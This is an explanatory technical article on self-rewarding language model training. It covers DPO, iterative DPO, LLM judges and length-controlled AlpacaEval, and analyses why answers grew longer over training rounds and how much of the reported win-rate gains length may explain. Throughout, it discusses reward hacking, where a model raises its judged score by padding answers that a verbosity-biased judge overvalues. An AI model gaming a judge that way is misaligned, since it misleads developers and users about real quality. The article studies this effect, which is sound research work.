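# Response length growth in self-rewarding language model training

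## Background: training a model on its own judgments

Self-rewarding training fine-tunes a large language model on its own judgments. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and is then updated to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model repeats the process. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) introduced the method. Between the first and third versions of the paper's model, its win rate on a widely used benchmark roughly doubled, while the average length of its answers more than doubled. The benchmark's grader was also a language model, and many such graders favour long answers, so it is unclear how much the answers improved.

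### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. After pretraining on a large body of text, a model usually undergoes supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. A preference pair provides information that imitation lacks, which is which of two answers is better. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

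The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number, so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. They then adjust the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with one loss, which goes by the initials DPO. For a single preference pair it is

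$$-\log \sigma\big[\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \text{with} \quad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs in the dataset. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant the developer picks.

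The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the self-rewarding experiment, the quantity in the square brackets rises from 0 to 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it has the largest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

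The reference model is there because of the drift penalty in RLHF. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for an answer, the model that best trades reward against drift has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, following the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, that the probability of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. So $\beta$ keeps its meaning from RLHF: a larger value holds the model closer to the reference. The derivation also yields a by-product, the implicit reward $\beta \log \rho(y)$, a score for any answer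 that needs nothing beyond the two models' probabilities.

The loss uses the preference labels as given and has no separate term for length. If the chosen answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, the model can learn to write longer answers, along with any other traits that distinguish the chosen answers.

### Iterative DPO

DPO in its original form runs once, on a fixed dataset. As the model changes, its answers resemble those in the dataset less, and further training on the same pairs gives poorer results than training on fresh ones. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed Iterative DPO, which repeats the process. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on human preference pairs. The updated model then wrote four answers to each of a new set of prompts, a reward model scored them, and the highest and lowest scorers became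 a new preference pair. A second round of training on the old and new pairs together raised the model's win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI system, from 50.2% to 53.6%, as judged by language models.

That is a modest gain from one extra round. Later work kept the recipe of sampling, labelling and training, but varied the details. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous round's model as the new reference in each round. The parameter $\beta$ therefore restrains how far the model can move in a single round, but nothing in the loss restrains its total distance from the original model. This matters for any quantity that can creep upward over many rounds.

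### Prompting a model to act as judge

An ordinary language model can produce labels when prompted to. A program inserts the user's request and an answer into a template with grading instructions, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts the grade from the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pairwise comparison, in which the judge model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, in which it scores one answer. Either form can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics problems. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so single-answer grading needs fewer judgments when there are many answers, though it may miss small differences between two answers.

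Yuan and colleagues used single-answer grading on a scale from 0 to 5. Their prompt adds points one at a time:

- The first point is for an answer that is relevant, even if incomplete.
- The second is for addressing a substantial part of the question.
- The third is for answering its basic elements in a useful way.
- The fourth is for a direct, comprehensive and well-organized reply written from the perspective of an AI assistant.
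- The fifth is for an answer that fits the question exactly, reflects expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

The judge writes a justification of at most 100 words and then the score. The rubric's wording favors both longer and shorter answers, since an answer must be comprehensive to earn the fourth point and free of padding to earn the fifth. Scores vary between attempts because the model samples its text at random, so the experimenters averaged three scores for each answer.

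Small changes to such a prompt can greatly affect how often the judge agrees with human raters. The same fine-tuned model ordered pairs of answers as human raters had in 65.1% of cases with the additive prompt, but in only 26.6% with an earlier five-point prompt that described the scores as a choice between quality levels.

Stronger models are better judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. On a different set of questions, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, measured 65% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, against 66% among the annotators. A judge can agree with people this often and still be consistently biased. Zheng and colleagues named one such bias verbosity bias, where a judge favours a longer answer even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate.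 *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the strength and even the direction of this bias differ between families of models.

### Three sources of labels

Iterative DPO works the same way whatever the source of its labels. Xu and colleagues used a fixed external reward model trained on human preferences. Another language model can also judge the answers. This is one form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a family of methods that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, trace through work at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained grades its own answers, and after each update the new version does both the answering and the grading. Chen and colleagues also get their labels from the model being trained, but they rank its answers by the implicit reward defined above instead of prompting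 it for grades.

Cost is one reason to move away from human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a preference label costs about $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a language model, excluding expenses such as training the annotators. Dubois and colleagues put the price of a thousand simulated labels in AlpacaFarm at $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human annotation. Commercial developers work at a much larger scale. Meta, for example, used more than a million human annotations for Llama 2.

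Using another language model as the judge would be just as cheap. The reason to have a model judge itself is that a frozen judge cannot improve. A reward model learns from answers written by an early version of the language model. As the language model improves, its answers look less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less trustworthy. A reward model trained on human preferences may also never judge better than the people who supplied them. Yuan and colleagues wanted to remove both limits. Grading an answer against written criteria is a form of instruction following, so they expected that a model that got better at following instructions would also become a better judge and give itself better labels in the next round. They thought this effect would probably saturate in practice.

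*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback statistically, as a proxy for the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. The outcome then depends largely on how errors in the proxy affect training. A textbook of the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". Noise tends to average out over thousands of pairs, but a systematic preference does not, and when the same network writes and judges the answers, no new human labels are added between rounds to correct it.

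### AlpacaEval 2 and the raw win rate

These experiments often use a language model to grade the finished system as well as to judge answers during training. In self-rewarding training, the training judge is the model itself, and its scores determine which answers count as chosen. The evaluation judge, usually some version of GPT-4, scores the finished system on a benchmark. Using a different model for evaluation guards against a system doing well only because it rates its own answers highly, but it offers less protection if both judges give higher scores to the same superficial features. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that using language models in both roles might call for a deeper analysis than they had given.

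Papers in this literature repeatedly use the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Its 805 prompts come from the earlier AlpacaFarm project, which assembled them from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They are everyday requests, such as for help with neater handwriting or a discussion of the causes of the Great Depression. Most have no single correct answer that a program could check.

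*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The tested system answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in late 2023, supplies a reference answer to each. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested system's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself. Win rates against different references are not comparable, so the 53.6% that Xu and colleagues reported against Davinci-003 does not show how their model would have scored against GPT-4 Turbo.

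The raw win rate does not correct for length, so it is easy to change by prompting a model for shorter or longer answers. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the benchmark twice more, and its raw win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. They therefore introduced the length-controlled (LC) win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested system's answers and the reference answers were equally long.

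Papers measure response length in different units. Chen and colleagues count the characters in an answer, whereas the length penalty they build on, from Park and colleagues, is calculated in tokens. A token is roughly four characters of English text, so a difference of 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, and figures from different papers need converting before they can be compared.

A longer answer may be better because it covers a case that a shorter one left out or gives an example that makes an explanation clear, and a fair judge should reward that. But the same judge may also reward length for its own sake, and training on those rewards would produce longer answers whether or not they were more useful. The raw win rate goes up in both cases, so when length and judged quality rise together, the win rate alone doesn't show how much of the rise is improvement.

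## The first self-rewarding experiment and its lengthening answers

Yuan and colleagues ran the self-rewarding loop on one base model with one set of starting data, and described their results as preliminary. The experiment still became the standard reference for the method, and is the first record of the growth in response length.

### From the seed data to the third model

The base model, M0, was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 before any fine-tuning. The experimenters turned it into M1 by supervised fine-tuning on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. One set, which taught the model to follow instructions, held 3,200 English prompts that opened conversations, each paired with the answer volunteers had ranked best.

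The other set, used to train the model to judge answers, held 1,630 examples (1,775 in the paper's first version). Open Assistant contains rankings but no written justifications or scores out of five, so the experimenters generated these with a model trained on the 3,200 instruction examples alone. The model graded answers that the volunteers had ranked, and the experimenters kept its gradings only where the scores put the answers in the volunteers' order. This model was also the baseline for later comparisons.

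After that, the loop needed no new human labels. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts modeled on eight examples. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times, averaging the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. This gave 3,964 pairs, and training M1 on them with DPO produced M2. M2 then wrote and graded its own answers in the same way, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M3.

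The rule for choosing pairs sets no minimum score difference. An average of three whole-number grades changes in steps of a third of a point, so a single grade can decide which answer counts as chosen. DPO then labels that pair the same way as one with scores of 5 and 1. A slight but consistent bias in the judge's grades can therefore decide many close pairs.

A second language model, Anthropic's Claude 2, helped determine when to stop each round of DPO. The experimenters saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each save's answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous save. If Claude 2 favoured long answers, this procedure would have tended to keep the wordier saves.

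Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. Without the 1,630 judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give clustered at 4. Most pairs were therefore unusable, leaving 541 for the first round and 429 for the second, and the resulting models lagged far behind M2 and M3. In another variant, they dropped the rejected answers and fine-tuned on 11,254 additional answers that had scored a perfect 5. That model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so it had not improved. The gains in the main experiment thus depended on contrasting high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and training on that contrast also includes any difference in length between them.

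### How the scoring prompt treats length

The rubric can penalize an incomplete answer more than a padded one. An answer that leaves out much of what the user asked can miss the second and third points as well as the fourth, which requires comprehensiveness. A complete but padded answer need only miss the fifth, which requires that nothing be extraneous. An answer can earn the first point despite "some irrelevant content", and the fourth despite slight room for improvement in "clarity, conciseness or focus".

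No criterion subtracts points for length, and the prompt doesn't tell the judge to ignore it. The 100-word limit applies only to the judge's justification. A model following this rubric could reasonably score a full answer above a short one when the user's needs were unclear. It is unknown how much the rubric contributed to the growth, because Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the full loop with a different one.

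### Length and win rate, round by round

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M3 relative to M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | 2.3 times |
| Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% | 2.1 times |

Yuan and colleagues give the lengths in a passage about their training data without stating a unit, but characters are by far the most likely. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), who introduced a related method called Self-Play Preference Optimization, list the same three numbers in a column of AlpacaEval lengths, and AlpacaEval measures length in characters. If the unit were tokens, M3's average answer would be about 1,900 words long, which is implausible for everyday requests. If the unit is characters, the average grew from around 180 words to a little over 400.

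The first round added 460 characters and 5.4 percentage points to the win rate, while the second added 1,000 characters and 5.1 points. The win rate therefore rose less than half as much per added character in the second round. This could mean that length was losing its effect on the evaluation judge, or that the answers' quality was improving more slowly while their length grew faster, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

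Few of the benchmark's prompts seem to have needed such long answers. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo estimate, without seeing any answers, how long a response each of the 805 prompts needed. It put 504 of them (63%) at three sentences or fewer and only 32 at two paragraphs or more. The self-rewarding models still gained in every group, including the prompts judged to need only one sentence. A need for long answers therefore cannot explain most of the gains, though better answers could.

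The win rate rose for most kinds of request but improved little or not at all on mathematics and logical reasoning. The experimenters took this as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. Extra text may also have been less persuasive in mathematics, because an evaluation judge can check a mathematical answer more conclusively than advice or an essay.

### Comparisons judged by GPT-4 and by people

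Yuan and colleagues also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie when the two judgments disagreed.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 against the baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
| M3 against M2 | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |
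| M3 against the baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% |

After training on the judging examples, M1 performed about as well as the baseline, so the improvement began with the preference pairs. The later margins are far too large to be due to chance. Reversing the order of the answers controls for a judge's bias towards the first answer, but not for a bias towards longer answers, because the order doesn't affect their length.

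Gains were more modest on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The overall score rose from 6.78 for M1 to 7.01 for M2 and 7.25 for M3. Role-play improved most, from 7.65 to 8.73, and coding barely improved, from 4.10 to 4.20. Reasoning rose from 4.35 to 4.80 over the loop but ended below the baseline's 5.30. A GPT-4 bias toward longer answers could have raised these scores too, though the overall score rose by less than half a point while answers became 2.3 times as long.

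In a small human evaluation, the experimenters compared the baseline's answers to 50 prompts, chosen at random from their test set, with those of M1, M2 and M3. Three of the paper's authors judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority verdict counted. The advantage over the baseline grew with each version of the model, as it did in GPT-4's judgments.

This makes it unlikely that the ranking was a quirk of GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about quality apart from length, because people may also favour long answers, and annotators could see the length of each answer even though the models' names were hidden. An annotator who knew that later models wrote more could often have guessed which was which. The sample is also too small to detect small differences, since a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The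 comparison would have been more informative with outside annotators and pairs of answers matched for length.

### Results that longer answers cannot easily raise

Some of the measurements did not depend on a judge reading a long answer. Yuan and colleagues tested the model's own accuracy as a judge on Open Assistant answers that volunteers had ranked and that were kept out of training. The other measurements were standard benchmarks with known correct answers.

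| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

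The rise in judging accuracy is the paper's main support for its claim that the model gets better at producing training labels as it gets better at answering. Most of the rise came before the loop started, from the judging examples used to train M1. The two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 points, even though the loop contained no new judging examples. The experimenters suggest that better instruction following carried over to judging.

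The test is weak evidence about length bias, however. People wrote all the answers in it, so it doesn't measure how well M2 graded the longer, model-written answers from which M3 learned. The volunteers' rankings may also favour longer answers, in which case a judge with the same preference would score well. And a judge can agree with the volunteers on most pairs but still make frequent mistakes at the top of the scale, which matter most because the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. Answers that M3 gave a perfect 5 were the volunteers' favourite only 43.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for M1 and 44.3% for M2.

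M3 scored between 2.6 and 4.4 points lower than M1 on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and Natural Questions, while MMLU was flat. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models mostly maintain their performance, and they point out that ARC-Challenge and several similar tests are poor matches for what the loop trains. In those tests the model writes no answer, and the experimenters take the option it rates most probable. That defence applies less well to GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model must produce the answer. On GSM8K, M3 still scored above the baseline, so it lost only part of M1's gain.

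Despite these declines, M3's everyday answers were not necessarily worse than M1's, because a model can explain a recipe more helpfully while becoming slightly worse at recalling facts. But the declines give no evidence that the loop added knowledge or reasoning ability, so the higher win rate more likely came from presentation, completeness and length.

### Why the design cannot separate length from quality

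Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the growing length "may be a factor in relative performance". They said the "known correlation between length and estimated quality" needed more study, both in general and in their own results. They also left open whether reward hacking could occur in their framework. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure, for example by writing longer answers when the judge overvalues length.

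The experiment does not vary length and training separately. M3 had two rounds of preference training that M1 did not, and its answers are more than twice as long. Every measure of answer quality that rose was based on comparing or grading whole answers, so it reflects both differences.

Running the loop again with chosen and rejected answers of similar length would have helped. So would prompting M1 to write answers as long as M3's and measuring its win rate, which would have taken less compute. Dubois and colleagues' prompting experiment with GPT-4 Turbo indicates how much length might matter, since the model's concise and detailed answers differed by 41 points in raw win rate. M1 was a much weaker model and might have had less of value to add, but a rise of 10.5 points is well within the range that a change in length can produce on this benchmark.

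Some of the extra length may have come from the loop teaching the model to answer requests more completely. M1 had learned to answer from volunteers' writing, and its answers, which averaged 180 words, may have left some requests only partly answered. The data are also compatible with a model that learned to pad, or with a mixture of the two.

### The missing length-controlled win rate

A length-controlled win rate would have been the obvious check, but Dubois and colleagues introduced it only in April 2024, three months after the experiment. No length-controlled win rates appear to have been published for M1, M2 or M3 since. In May 2024, Wu and colleagues listed the three models' raw win rates and lengths but put a dash in the length-controlled column. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later variant of Wu and colleagues' self-play method, also has a dash there. Other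 papers, including *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), report length-controlled results for self-rewarding training, but they use newer base models.

The missing length correction would probably raise M1's win rate and lower M3's, shrinking the improvement between them. Among the smaller models that Chen, Zhu and colleagues list, the length-controlled win rate is higher than the raw rate where answers average less than about 1,900 characters, and lower where they average more than about 2,000. For example, Snorkel, a model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, averaged 2,736 characters, and its win rate fell from 30.2% to 26.4% after the correction. This is an extrapolation from other models, and it is not enough to estimate how much the improvement would shrink.

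The comparison with commercial systems looks even less reliable. The paper's abstract reports that M3 outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 0613 (the June 2023 version of GPT-4), and its raw win rate was higher, at 20.4% against 17.2%, 16.9% and 15.8%. But Wu and colleagues give length-controlled win rates of 28.2%, 24.4% and 30.2% for the same three systems. To stay ahead of even the lowest of these, M3 would have to gain more than 4 points from length control, which usually lowers the scores of models with answers as long as M3's.

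## How a judge's preference for length becomes longer answers

Answers grew longer in each round of the first self-rewarding experiment, although no part of the procedure is designed to lengthen them. The likely explanation is that the judge scores long answers slightly too high and later steps amplify this bias. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one turns the slight bias into a large difference in length, and DPO can then lengthen the model's answers by more than the pairs would suggest. The next round starts with this wordier model. Researchers have measured some of these steps directly, but others are inferred, and no published experiment appears to have followed all of them in a single run.

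### Testing judges with padded answers

*Judging the Judges* separates length from quality by padding answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on subjects from mathematics to creative writing, then wrote an expanded version of each answer that added elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Five judge models compared the two versions. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

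| Judge | Minimal prompt | Rubric and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

The setup in the right-hand column is closer to self-rewarding training, where the judge also applies a rubric and explains its score. In that setup, all five judges favoured the longer answer. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, and either criterion could have led a judge to reward elaboration.

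The same judges compared 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. With the minimal prompt, they preferred the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A bias toward length does no harm on pairs like these, because the longer answer is also the complete one.

A score based on only 50 pairs has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude may have had no bias under the minimal prompt. Sixteen of the "expansions" were shorter than the originals, although the scoring used actual length. One of the paper's main claims, that every judge prefers conciseness, contradicts its figures and seems to predate a correction to them. The judges also compared answers side by side, whereas a self-rewarding judge grades them one at a time. Applying the result to Yuan and colleagues' model, an older Llama fine-tuned to grade its own answers, is therefore an inference.

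### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt, and its judge adds 0.3 points for every 1,000 characters. The figures here are invented.

| Answer | Characters | True quality | Added for length | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 4.27 |
| B | 1,200 | 4.2 | 0.36 | 4.56 |
| C | 1,500 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 4.55 |
| D | 2,100 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 4.63 |

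The judge gives D the highest score and A the lowest, so D becomes the chosen answer and A the rejected one. D is 1,200 characters longer than A but no better. B, the best answer, isn't in the pair. An unbiased judge would have chosen B, with A and D tied for last place. The chosen answer would then have been 300 characters longer than the rejected one if A was rejected, or 900 characters shorter if D was.

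The effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Assume that length and quality are unrelated among the answers to a prompt, and that both vary roughly according to a normal distribution. The expected length gap between the chosen and rejected answers is then

$$G = c \, s_L \, d_N.$$

Here $s_L$ is the standard deviation of the answers' lengths and $c$ is the correlation between length and the judge's score. The factor $d_N$ is the expected distance, in standard deviations, between the largest and smallest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two draws, 2.06 for four and 2.70 for seven.

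With a standard deviation of 500 characters and the same bias as before, length contributes 0.15 points to the spread of scores. If quality and random judging error together contribute 0.4 points, length explains only 12% of the variance in scores, and $c$ is about 0.35. The expected gap is still 360 characters when the model writes four answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. It rises to 475 characters with seven answers, the number used in several later experiments.

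Averaging several scores for each answer reduces random error but not the bias, so the correlation between length and score rises.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the "length explosion" in self-rewarding training to this combination of a biased judge and selection of the extremes. It also reports a run of the self-rewarding loop with a selection rule that favours shorter answers when scores are close. In that run, average length stayed between 1,940 and 2,005 characters for four rounds. This supports the selection argument because the rule changes only which answers form a pair, not the judge's scores.

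### DPO can lengthen answers beyond its data

Even a small length gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the training pairs can lead to much longer answers after training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations with an assistant and one for summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, far longer than the typical answer in either set. Smaller values of $\beta$, which allow more drift from the reference model, produced longer answers.

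In a run on the conversation data, answers had almost doubled in length by the time the model had seen a tenth of the pairs. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, and further training only increased length and drift. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns length quickly but fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

A simplified model shows how a gap of four tokens can have such a large effect. Suppose the model ends its answer with the same probability $h$ at each token, which makes the average length $1/h$. The conversation data fit this assumption fairly well, because a constant stopping probability gives a standard deviation close to the mean, and the standard deviation there is about 74 tokens. Suppose also that training can change only the stopping probability, from $h$ to $h'$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the log of the ratio $\rho(y)$ in the DPO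 loss is then $aL$ plus a constant, with

$$a = \log \frac{1-h'}{1-h}.$$

The constant cancels between the two answers. If $D$ is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's, the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta a D)$. When $\beta a D$ is small, its average over the pairs is lowest at

$$a \approx \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[D]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]}.$$

In the conversation data, $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is 3.9 tokens, and $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$ is about 10,900 if the two lengths in a pair vary independently. With $\beta = 0.1$, these values give $a \approx 0.0072$, and the average answer grows from 78 tokens to about 173. With $\beta = 0.5$, it grows only to 87. With $\beta = 0.05$, the loss keeps falling as $h'$ approaches zero, so answers would never end.

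Real models are more complicated, since their stopping probability depends on what they have written and training ends after a limited number of steps. But the calculation shows why the overshoot is possible. The model can stop at any token, so lowering the stopping probability slightly at each one makes the answer much longer.

Park and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, based on DPO's implicit reward. Length had little or no relationship with this reward on the training data, but explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers the trained models wrote themselves. They conclude that DPO learns a reward that works on familiar answers but wrongly favours length on unfamiliar ones.

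However, part of that correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. It is the sum of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens in an answer. When the trained model generates the tokens, the expected value of each term is $\beta$ times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. Longer answers would therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the training had nothing to do with length. This makes the doubling in answer length stronger evidence of the problem than the regression.

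DPO also contributes to length growth within a self-rewarding loop. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares several methods on the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers initially averaged 1,324 characters. After four rounds of training the model to imitate the answers it had rated highest, the average was 1,487 characters. After four rounds of standard self-rewarding, which uses DPO to contrast the highest-rated answers with the lowest-rated ones, it was 1,882, an increase more than three times as large.

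The comparison also includes SPIN, which always takes the chosen answer from a fixed dataset and the rejected one from the current model. Its average answer length swung from 1,324 characters to 1,712, then to 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404. DPO may have overshot in both directions, making answers longer than the dataset's in one round and shorter in the next. Without the lengths of the dataset's answers, this is only a conjecture.

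### Why the growth can compound

Self-rewarding training has no fixed dataset to bring answer lengths back down. The current model writes both answers in each pair, and DPO trains only on the difference between them. If the average answer grows from 1,000 to 2,000 characters, the next round starts from 2,000.

That new starting point may also increase the length gap, because longer answers usually have more room to vary in length. Suppose the standard deviation in the earlier calculation doubles to 1,000 characters while everything else stays the same. Length then has twice the effect on the scores, and the expected gap with four answers rises from 360 to about 1,240 characters. The wider spread is an assumption, but it would fit the acceleration measured in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the second round of DPO increased average length by more than twice as much as the first.

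Using the latest model as the reference in each round also weakens the restraint on drift. If every round reached the ideal trade-off between reward and drift, with $r_t$ as the reward in round $t$, the model after $T$ rounds would satisfy

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)/\beta}.$$

If the reward stays the same, a single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ would produce this result. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are then equivalent to one round at about 0.033. In practice, training stops before reaching the ideal result, so the equivalence is rough. Park and colleagues measured longer answers at lower $\beta$, but only in a single round of training.

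The five-point scale may add to the problem. As a model improves, even its worst answers earn high scores, so the judge has less difference in quality to detect. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured this by having GPT-4o-mini rescore the pairs from each round with the same rubric. Over four rounds of standard self-rewarding, the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike. In meta-rewarding training, drift in the judge's scores can push the scores even closer together.

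When answers vary less in quality, the same length bias decides more pairs. In the earlier calculation, quality and random error contributed 0.4 points to the spread of scores. If that falls to 0.1 and the effect of length stays at 0.15, length explains 69% of the variance in scores instead of 12%, and the expected length gap rises from 360 to about 860 characters. There seems to be no published measurement of how many pairs length decides in later rounds. The maximum score also limits the effect, because an answer that already scores 5 can't gain from being longer, and answers with equal scores don't form a pair.

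### Shrinking contrast can also slow the growth

In the Llama 3.1 experiment, answers had almost stopped getting longer by the fourth round of self-rewarding. The four rounds added 243, 222, 76 and 17 characters to the average answer.

A shrinking contrast between the answers can explain this as well. When the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same, DPO's push toward one and its push away from the other almost cancel. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* puts this as a theorem:

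$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\| \le C\,\|\mathbf{h}_w - \mathbf{h}_l\|,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_w$ and $\mathbf{h}_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the theorem is better read as an idealized account than as a guarantee about a real model.

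A smaller difference in quality thus has opposing effects on length. The judge's bias decides a larger share of the pairs, but each pair changes the model less. The second effect seems to have been stronger in this experiment. A cap of 1,024 tokens on each sampled answer may also have slowed the growth in length, since it would have cut off the longest answers and probably lowered their scores. Yuan and colleagues' larger model had only two rounds of DPO, too few to tell whether its growth would have slowed too.

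The temporal method is meant to restore the contrast by taking the two answers from different versions of the model. In each round, the current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the updated pairs. Each round trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of standard self-rewarding.

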